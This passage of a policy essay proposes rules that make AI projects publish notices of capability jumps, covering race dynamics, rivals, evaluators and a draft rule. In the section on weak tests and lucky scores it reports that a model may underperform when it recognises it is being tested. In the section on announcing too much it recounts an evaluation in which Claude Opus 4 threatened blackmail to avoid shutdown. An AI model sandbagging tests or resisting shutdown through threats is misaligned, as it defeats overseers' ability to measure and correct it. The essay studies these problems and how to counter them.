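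A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level. The winner's safety level then depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own: s = µ / (en)
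- If each team knows only its own: s = c / (en − e + 1)
- If every team knows every capability: s = Δ / e, where Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams

A result above 1 means complete safety.

The third formula follows from the second team's choice. To beat a leader with safety level s, the second team has to lower its own safety level to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth roughly s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team won't try to overtake if s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, so the leader can keep s at Δ / e at most. A leader with a narrow lead therefore has to give up most of its precautions to stay ahead.

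The table applies the formulas for overall risk to several cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk of disaster is lowest in every row when teams are ignorant of their capability, but a project that tests its models can't remain ignorant of its own, so the last two columns are the relevant comparison for a notice rule. With two bitter rivals and a µ of 2, publicity raises the risk from 33% to 42%. With half the enmity and a µ of 1, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. With five teams, it makes almost no difference in the case shown.

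The risk varies widely around these averages. In the second row, a leader with a capability of 1.5 who knows nothing about its rival takes a 25% risk. If it then learns that the rival is at 1.4, it cuts its precautions until the risk is 90%. If it learns that the rival is at 0.5, it can choose complete safety. Publicity makes this leader more careful only if the rival is more than 0.75 behind.

The leading AI companies look more like the close pair. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, released within a few months of each other in 2026, were less than a point apart on Epoch AI's index. So the model of rival teams gives a reason to worry about notices between well-matched competitors. But it includes only those teams, with no regulator to demand precautions after reading a notice and no outside researcher to find a mistake, so it leaves out the benefits that a notice is meant to bring.

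### When small leads decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. They write k for a state's performance, which is c − s as before, and give state 1 this chance of beating state 2:

P = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2 in performance, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

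They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high and the states are bitter rivals. In the case they plot, this happens when m is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that two evenly matched states gain little by cutting corners, so knowing that they are close does less harm. That harm is outweighed by the benefit that states compete less when they learn they are far apart.

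It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive (high m) when the technology is a new version of an existing one and developers know how investment turns into progress. Both conditions describe AI fairly well. But no company has yet gained a lasting advantage from having a slightly better model for a few months. That could change if AI takes over AI research, since a small lead might then grow by itself. Notices about automated research are therefore the most likely to provoke rivals, but they are also among the notices the public most needs.

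The historical examples in the same paper support both sides. After the Soviet Union surprised the United States with the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to the American programme, which launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons secretly from the 1970s and avoided setting off a race with its rivals.

But secrecy also contributed to the missile race. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, when it had 40 itself. By 1965, the United States had built more than 1,000. Khrushchev's unchecked boast helped start this race, and an accurate public count might have prevented much of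 it. This is another reason to have an outside evaluator sign each notice.

The effect of a wide gap depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses another model of such races, in which a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

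### A visible lead as a target

In the 2013 model, a team that falls behind can only cut its own precautions or accept defeat. A real state could also attack the leader, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would. A rival close to a monopoly on very powerful AI endangers other states whether it loses control of its system or keeps it, so they have a reason to disable the project first. A state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

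This argument reverses one result of the race model, in which a wide and well-known lead is safest because the leader can take every precaution without losing. If the laggard can attack, such a lead may be the most dangerous, and a notice of it could prompt the attack.

Yet the paper favours more transparency between states. It warns that rumours alone can make a state fear that a rival is about to take dangerous risks. Inspections would help states distinguish a threatening project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. A government may overestimate what a secret project has achieved, and an accurate notice would then calm it.

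The dates in an announcement may matter more to rivals than the scores. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one develop arms. In that model, the strong state's estimate of when the weaker one will finish predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. A notice should therefore describe what a system can do now and omit the date by which the project expects to reach its next milestone.

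Advance notice of a large training run is harder to reconcile with this advice, because the notice is only useful if it includes roughly when training will end. The project could name the quarter instead of the exact day, and leave out which data centre it will use. Satellite images can show the largest data centres anyway, but not which run is happening inside.

### What rivals already know

Kokotajlo replies that secrecy does not work on the rivals who matter most. He no longer thinks that announcing milestones makes competitors race harder, and in the AI Futures Project essay he adds that the Chinese Communist Party will find out what American projects are doing even if the American public doesn't. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

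Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If they are right, a foreign state with good hackers can learn a project's score before the project finishes drafting its notice.

The reply is weaker for competitors in the same country. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn more from a notice. A company that learns it is nine points behind can show investors that figure to raise money to catch up. If the notice mentions a new kind of ability, it may also show rivals which line of research is worth trying.

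The main disagreement is over how much an announcement speeds up competitors, which nobody has measured. People in the industry talk to each other, change jobs and follow rumours, so a rival may already know the outline. In that case, the announcement mostly makes the rumour credible to outsiders. A disclosure rule could even slow progress, because a company that expects others to learn of its advances quickly has less reason to pay for secret research. This is more likely if the rule forces companies to publish their methods than if it covers only results.

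Kokotajlo's organisation has also made rough estimates of how much leaks when research itself is open. They belong to its AI 2040 scenario, in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI development, and they cover three possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and documents | About 67% |
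| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports and finished models; staff come and go | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; staff live on site and cannot communicate with outsiders | About 14% |

The group calls these very rough guesses, says it lacks security expertise and does not state how quickly the algorithms would leak. The figures are most useful for comparison. Publishing nearly all research adds only about 20 percentage points to what leaks under the filtered arrangement, where the main leak is people who remember the algorithms when they leave the building. A capability notice publishes no algorithms. Rivals could learn from it only that something worked, which is much less than they could learn by hiring someone who built it.

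### Silence is a signal too

A good notice rule also gives rivals information when a project says nothing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a project has passed some milestone. The project reports 90% of crossings by the deadline and never announces one that hasn't happened. If the deadline passes in silence, the rival's estimate falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.82 ≈ 2%

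If the project reported only half of its crossings, a rival that heard nothing would lower its estimate to 11%. So a rival learns more from silence when projects obey the rule more reliably.

Revealing a project's progress to rivals isn't always harmful. A government that was considering sabotage might relax when it learns that the project hasn't reached the milestone yet. But a competitor might see a chance to reach it first and work harder.

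Suppose the project instead publishes a scheduled report that gives only a broad band of capability. Before the report, the rival thought there was a 60% chance that the project was in the top band, and passing the milestone would certainly put it there. If the project reports the top band, the rival's estimate of the chance that it has passed the milestone rises from 20% to 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. If the project reports a lower band, the estimate falls to zero.

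| What the rival hears | Its estimate that the project has passed the milestone |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet, before the deadline | 20% |
| A notice of the crossing | 100% |
| Silence, if projects report 90% of crossings | 2% |
| Silence, if projects report 50% of crossings | 11% |
| A report naming the top band | 33% |
| A report naming a lower band | 0% |

Because the public and rivals read the same report, making it vaguer for rivals also makes it vaguer for the people it is supposed to inform. A citizen who began with the same 20% estimate would also reach only 33% after reading the band, whereas she would have learned from a clear notice that the project had passed the milestone.

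Spying makes this trade worse. Suppose the rival's spies detect 80% of real crossings and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there has been none. If they report a crossing, the rival's estimate rises from 20% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%. A clear notice would then raise it by only 20 percentage points, but would raise the citizen's by 80.

### Ways to reveal less

Fixed reporting dates hide the exact timing of a discovery. If every project reported on the first of the month, whether or not anything had happened, rivals would learn whether a project had passed a milestone but not on which day. A project that had not passed one would have to report that too, so rivals would not have to guess whether silence meant slow testing.

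Scheduled reports delay announcements. A result that arrives at a random time waits an average of about 15 days for a monthly report and 45 for a quarterly one. At Anthropic's recent pace, a project would gain about 1.2 ECI points during the first wait and 3.6 during the second. Fortnightly reports would add an average delay of a week, during which the project would gain about half a point. That delay is reasonable if sabotage is a serious concern. Otherwise the deadline of four business days is better.

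In a notice, a band suits a model's score better than the size of its gain. Replacing the score of 176 for Example Lab's M7 with a band of 175 to 180 would hide very little, because the 90% interval already runs from 173 to 179. But the size of the gain should stay as precise as the test allows, because a wide band could conceal the capability jump itself.

A project could also notify a regulator first and the public a month later. This makes sense when even naming the ability would put unpatched software at risk. The delay would keep the news mainly from domestic competitors and the public, since a foreign state with good spies might already have it. A rule could permit the delay if the project gives a specific reason and the notice becomes public automatically after 30 days. Without that deadline, the project could keep asking for more time.

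If all American developers follow the same rule, a company that announces a capability jump will also learn of its competitors' jumps. This reciprocity removes the unfairness of being the only company to disclose, but not the danger that two projects will discover they are almost level. Public announcements required by only one country would also inform foreign projects, which would not have to disclose anything in return.

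States could exchange promises and discoveries as well as notices. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side has a reason to keep its promise. When technological leadership is very valuable, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on the gap between the two sides. Trustworthy notices could help them measure that gap before they negotiate.

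### Missile launches

In an agreement signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gave the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile would come down. It went to the other government through special communication centres, not to the public.

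The agreement was meant to stop either side from mistaking a test for an attack, but it also let both sides keep some secrets. Neither had to explain how its missiles worked. A notice stayed valid for four days, so a country could postpone a launch slightly without explaining why. For a submarine launch, a country could give a broad part of an ocean as the launch area, without revealing the submarine's exact position.

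AI projects could copy missile notices' short list of facts and tolerance for approximate dates. But satellites and radar could detect a missile launch, so each side would soon know if the other had failed to announce one, whereas nobody outside an AI project can see its test scores. The closest equivalent to a launch in AI is a very large training run, since inspectors can check how much electricity a data centre uses and how busy its chips are. Two states that distrust each other should therefore probably start by exchanging notices of large training runs, and add capability notices when they have evaluators whom both accept.

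The missile agreement covered planned events, whereas a capability jump often comes as a surprise. A project can promise 24 hours' notice before it starts training a model or gives one to its staff, but not before it discovers an unexpected capability.

### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that China's uses the term "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open. The White House also did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two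 sides would share.

A public announcement of a capability jump helped push the United States and China towards new talks on AI. In May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments had discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel because Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed them both (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, but that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

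This is limited evidence against the view that news of a jump only makes rivals race harder. The same news may have persuaded both governments to spend more on AI, and they can hold talks while still racing.

Progress since September has been modest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they had agreed to establish the channel, but the article gave no opening date or threshold.

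The channel is also meant for accidents rather than capability jumps. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A model that was suddenly much better at AI research but had harmed nobody would fit neither description.

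Triolo points out that each government would first need its own system for making companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. The same order makes sense for capability notices, because a government can't reliably pass on news of a jump that its own companies don't have to report. Bessent's planned exchange on testing could help with the second step, since a shared threshold is of little use if the two countries run different tests. Triolo adds that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which favours short notices with no technical details.

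VOA also quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. If so, public notices have an advantage over a treaty, because one country can require them without waiting for the other. The Chinese government could read an American notice on the day it appeared but would have no obligation to reciprocate.

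### If the leading project belongs to a state

A notice from a state project is also a statement by its government, and rivals will ask why the government made it. It could be a warning, like the Soviet premier's boast about missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states sometimes reveal a capability to deter others, citing the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. Other states would therefore have reason to doubt the notice's figures unless an evaluator outside that government had checked them.

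If the project is also far ahead, the race model suggests that it has room to be careful, but the sabotage argument suggests that it is in the greatest danger. The government could reduce that danger by sending other states the same notice through a diplomatic channel an hour or two before publication and having technical staff available to answer questions. This would help prevent a misunderstanding without giving rivals more information than the public gets.

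The government would also be tempted to claim that any notice would help the enemy. Kokotajlo expects project leaders and the executive branch to exaggerate this harm, since foreign spies will probably know most of what a notice contains. The legislative committee that receives the confidential version should therefore decide whether to withhold a notice on security grounds. It should ask what a rival would learn from the notice that its spies could not already have found out.

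## How triggers are evaded and what makes that harder

A project that wants to keep a capability jump quiet may not need a security excuse. It can try to keep its results below the trigger, so that no notice is ever due. There are six main ways to do this:

| Method | Possible trace | Main counter |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a training run or a gain | Several runs built on the same weights; a series of gains just below the trigger | Count linked runs and unreported gains together |
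| Delaying a test or a release | Staff using a model that has no test results | Deadlines that run from first internal use |
| Testing with little effort | Scores well below what staff get from the model in daily work | An outside evaluator repeats the test |
| Choosing a favourable harness | Internal tools that work much better than the tested harness | A common harness, plus the project's own best one |
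| Redefining the measure | A threshold that changes shortly before a result | No changes for models already in training |
| Training on the test | High scores on old tasks and lower ones on new tasks | New tasks that outsiders keep secret |

None of these traces proves bad faith. Developers often train in stages for good technical reasons, for example, and tests do run late.

### Splitting a run or a gain

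Suppose a rule requires notice of any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A project could plan four runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with each run after the first starting from the previous run's weights. No single run would meet the trigger, but the final model would have received 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training.

A project can split a capability gain in the same way, by reporting two five-point improvements instead of one ten-point improvement. This fails if the rule measures gains from the last model the project reported. The three-month minimum in Anterola and colleagues' rate trigger similarly stops a company from hiding a fast gain in a string of monthly updates.

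A project that divides an ability among several models is harder to deal with. One model might find software flaws, another write the attacks and a third choose the targets. Each would fail a test that requires a complete cyberattack, though together they could pass it. The rule should therefore apply to the best system the project can assemble from all its models.

### How states count military exercises

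The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules agreed by the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, shows how splitting works in practice. Under the 2011 version, a state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops, and must also invite observers if there are 13,000 or more. Enough tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery pieces trigger the same duties even with fewer troops.

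Before the Zapad exercise of September 2017, Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part, just under the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Western governments accused Russia of presenting one large exercise as several smaller ones. Russia maintained that its other drills at the time were separate. Germany's defence minister expected more than 100,000 troops, while some independent estimates were much lower but still far above 13,000.

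The dispute is hard to settle because the rule covers troops in the same exercise under a single operational command, so two governments could agree on how many soldiers were in the field but disagree about how many exercises there were.

An exemption also lets a state wait until an exercise starts to announce it, if the troops themselves had no warning. In February 2014, as Russian forces were moving into Crimea, Russia began a snap exercise that by its own count involved 150,000 troops. An AI rule that exempted "experimental" models would give projects a similar way to evade it.

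The rule should define linked training runs by facts that a project can't easily rearrange. A clause might read:

> Training runs count as one if a later run starts from an earlier run's weights or trains mainly on its outputs. The count restarts after each notice. A project that claims two runs are unrelated must prove this to the evaluator.

Without the second sentence, the total would grow forever, because most new models owe something to an earlier one.

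### Delaying a test or a release

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a company could evade their rule by delaying a release until its yearly rate of improvement falls below the threshold. They suggest that outside auditors may then have to observe the company's capabilities directly.

Measuring from the date of internal use removes most of the benefit of delay. The project could then gain from a delay only by keeping the model from its own staff, which would slow its progress.

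Delaying a test is more useful to a project, because staff can use the model every day before anyone measures it. The 14-day limit on testing proposed earlier addresses this if someone can compare the access logs with the test records. The evaluator also needs versions of the model saved partway through training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the final version, so testing only that version could not have caught them.

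### Weak tests and lucky scores

A project can get a low score by giving the model few attempts, little money or poor tools. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the harness alone can change a score.

A model may also underperform when it recognises that it is being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

A project can evade a trigger by repeating even a sound test until it produces a low score by chance. Example Lab's model M7, from the specimen notice, scored nine points above M6, and the trigger was eight points. The 90% interval for that gain was three points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the true gain is nine points and each test has an independent error of that size, one test has a 29% chance of showing a gain of less than eight. With five tests, the chance of at least one such result is 82%, and the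 project could report that result as the official score. Repeating the test would help the project less in practice, because it doesn't remove errors that come from the choice of tasks.

A dated log of every evaluation, including abandoned ones, would make this much harder. If Example Lab had to report the average of its five tests, the chance of a result below eight would fall to about 11%. The project should number the entries and send the evaluator a digital fingerprint of each one on the same day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The evaluator can't learn the results from the fingerprints but can use them to check later that nobody has altered or removed an entry. Someone could still leave a test out of the log, so the evaluator should also compare the log with the project's computing records.

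### Changing the measure

Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a possible danger in its policy but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues point out that the company dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, without ever setting a threshold. Less than two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the rewrite also means the company is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another developer has released one first.

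A notice rule that relied on Anthropic's own list would have lost its cyber trigger just when it was needed. The removal doesn't show that Anthropic meant to hide a result, and the company published a great deal about Mythos Preview's cyber ability. A project should be able to propose new thresholds, but they should apply only to models whose training starts after the change.

### Training on the test

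SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard coding test for new models. OpenAI published it in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems:

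- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name, which the problem never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem hadn't asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out whether they had seen the tasks before. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

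These two flaws distort scores in opposite directions. About 82 of the benchmark's problems (16%) are faulty, so a model that solved all the others without having seen any answers would score about 84%. A trigger set at 90% might therefore fire only for a model that had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it did so entirely from memory, this added 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

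Training a model on the test can help a developer avoid a later notice, because it raises the baseline for the next model. If the old model's score is six points too high, the next model's real gain will look six points smaller. This can happen without any intention to cheat, since the test problems come from public code that many developers use for training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were so lax that incomplete solutions could pass. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A trigger set to fire at every 10-point gain would have fired several times during that rise, and nobody could have been sure how much of the rise was real.

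A benchmark needs an independent audit before it goes into a rule. Outsiders should write the tasks privately and keep them out of public code. They should also hold some tasks back from each test, because a project that runs the test on its own computers can record the questions.

### Announcing too much

A project may also want to announce a jump it hasn't made. A high score can attract investors, and an alarming one may persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

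Accusations of exaggeration are easier to find than proof of it. A 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, found that many tests for scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said this showed that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". In the best-known of these tests, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair if he shut it down. The result was mentioned in Congress, but most news coverage didn't emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. The researchers replied that shocking demonstrations help people understand real dangers.

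These tests measured behaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether companies exaggerate capabilities. But an inflated capability notice would do lasting damage, because it would also raise the baseline, which could help a project hide part of its next jump. If Example Lab reported 180 for M7 instead of 176, its next notice would be due at 188 instead of 184.

The rule should require an evaluator's signature on voluntary notices as well, and should punish deliberate overstatement as severely as concealment.

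### Using several measures

A rule can also use several measures, so that a project has to manipulate more than one. How they are combined matters a great deal. Suppose there are three independent measures, each of which detects 80% of real jumps and gives a false alarm 5% of the time:

| Notice is due when | Real jumps caught | False alarms | Real jumps caught if the project disables one measure |
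|---|---|---|---|
| Any one measure fires | 99% | 14% | 96% |
| Two of the three fire | 90% | 0.7% | 64% |
| All three fire | 51% | 0.01% | 0% |

If a project had to announce a jump only when all the measures fired, it could evade the rule by suppressing one of them. Requiring only two to fire is better, but the project could still hide one third of its jumps. It is best to require a provisional notice when any one measure fires and have the evaluator investigate why the others did not. Because the measures often share benchmarks, some of their errors would coincide, so combining them would help less than the table suggests.

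### Employees and penalties

Employees are likely to be the first to know about a hidden test or an undisclosed model. California's SB 53 gives special protections to staff who report violations, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs benchmarks might have to rely on general whistleblower law. A notice rule should protect anyone, including contractors, who reports a missed trigger in good faith, even if they are wrong.

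A fine deters a project from staying silent only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the project gains by silence. If a project would gain $20 million and has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $80 million. If outside checks raise that chance to 80%, a fine of just over $25 million is enough. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A fine for each day of delay, based on revenue, would be a stronger deterrent.

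State officials are willing to take a leading developer to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The case concerns what the models did, so it won't settle how a court would treat a developer's failure to announce a capability jump.

Another approach is to make evasion less tempting. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a wide gap between the capabilities a project must report and those that would force it to stop. A project has less reason to hide a result if reporting it doesn't halt the work.

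### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

Most of these checks depend on an outsider with access to the project. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since set up very different arrangements.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with these evaluators as they would with a colleague. On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo and Transluce study how AI models behave, and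 Goodfire analyses the models' internal workings.

| Evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data or legally privileged information; usually no model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Six people for four months; prior approval needed for substantive talks with staff |
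| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings about the company, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

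Even METR's rights have not ensured that readers see the evidence. In the October report on the pace of Anthropic's research, the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. A notice rule should therefore forbid companies from ever removing the score, the size of the gain, the test conditions or the date the notice period began.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the other terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo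 establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

This last condition could be a serious obstacle if an employee mentions an unlisted test. Apollo would have to find the test's records, which might be outside its agreed access.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes it falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, but the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

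For a capability notice, what evaluators are asked to assess is a bigger problem than the limits on their access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as the subjects. Those are important, but an evaluator could assess all three without reporting how much more capable an unreleased model was. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to what a notice needs, because METR has already measured the company's pace of progress.

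OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This delay makes sense for security flaws but should not apply to capability results, because a test score doesn't need fixing.

Outside investigators also have a lot to read. *Mother Jones* reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is probably right about a full audit, but a small team could check a single trigger by rerunning the tests on two models and reading one log.

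Both companies chose their own evaluators and can end a voluntary programme. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and ensure their funding. A law could go further and let a public office assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no project could choose a lenient one.

### What still works if a state runs the project

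The Vienna Document is a warning here, because it asks states to report on themselves. A state has to accept only three inspections a year, each by at most four people for up to 48 hours, and the document sets no penalties. The same weaknesses could easily appear in the rules for a state AI project:

| Countermeasure | Would it still work? |
|---|---|
| Tests held by outsiders | Yes, if the testers have security clearance and don't answer to the project |
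| Embedded evaluators | Only if the legislature chooses them and they can report to it directly |
| Dated logs | Yes, if the legislature's auditors receive the fingerprints |
| Several measures | Yes, but someone outside the project has to see the results |
| A clause on linked runs | Only if the project doesn't interpret it |
| Protection for employees | Only with a legal way to report classified information |
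| Fines | No, because the government would be paying itself |

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several replacement safeguards for a project run by the US government. Staff who disagree with a safety decision could use a formal dissent channel that has to resolve their complaint, and a representative would speak for them to keep them anonymous. The law would protect employees who disclosed information if they reasonably believed that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. Specialised internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks.

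Internal channels would help the government find out what its own project was doing, but they wouldn't inform the public. For that, staff need protected access to the legislative committee that receives the confidential version of each notice, and the committee needs the power to publish.

Controlling what the project may do next is the best substitute for a fine. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Such a board could refuse permission for the next run until the project had completed its evaluation log and published any required notice.

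## Testing a complete rule on past data and revising it

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government-run AGI project calls for reports at fixed intervals, at steps in effective compute, and when a model reaches listed capabilities. These three occasions also make a good outline for a public rule. She combines them because new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and because nobody can reliably predict performance from training compute.

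For example, Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored about three points higher on the ECI.

The draft below adds a fourth trigger, a gain of five points on the ECI:

> A project must publish a notice:
>
> 1. on the first day of each quarter, with its best current results, even if nothing has changed;
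> 2. when a model's effective compute reaches four times that of the last model reported under this clause;
> 3. when the project can no longer rule out that its best system has a capability on the list;
> 4. when its best system scores at least five ECI points above the score in its last notice under this clause.
>
> Notices under clauses 2 to 4 are due within four business days. Every capability on the list must have a reporting level well below the level at which work must stop.

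A five-point gain is about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI may rescale the index, so a final text should define the gain as a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so that rescaling couldn't change the rule.

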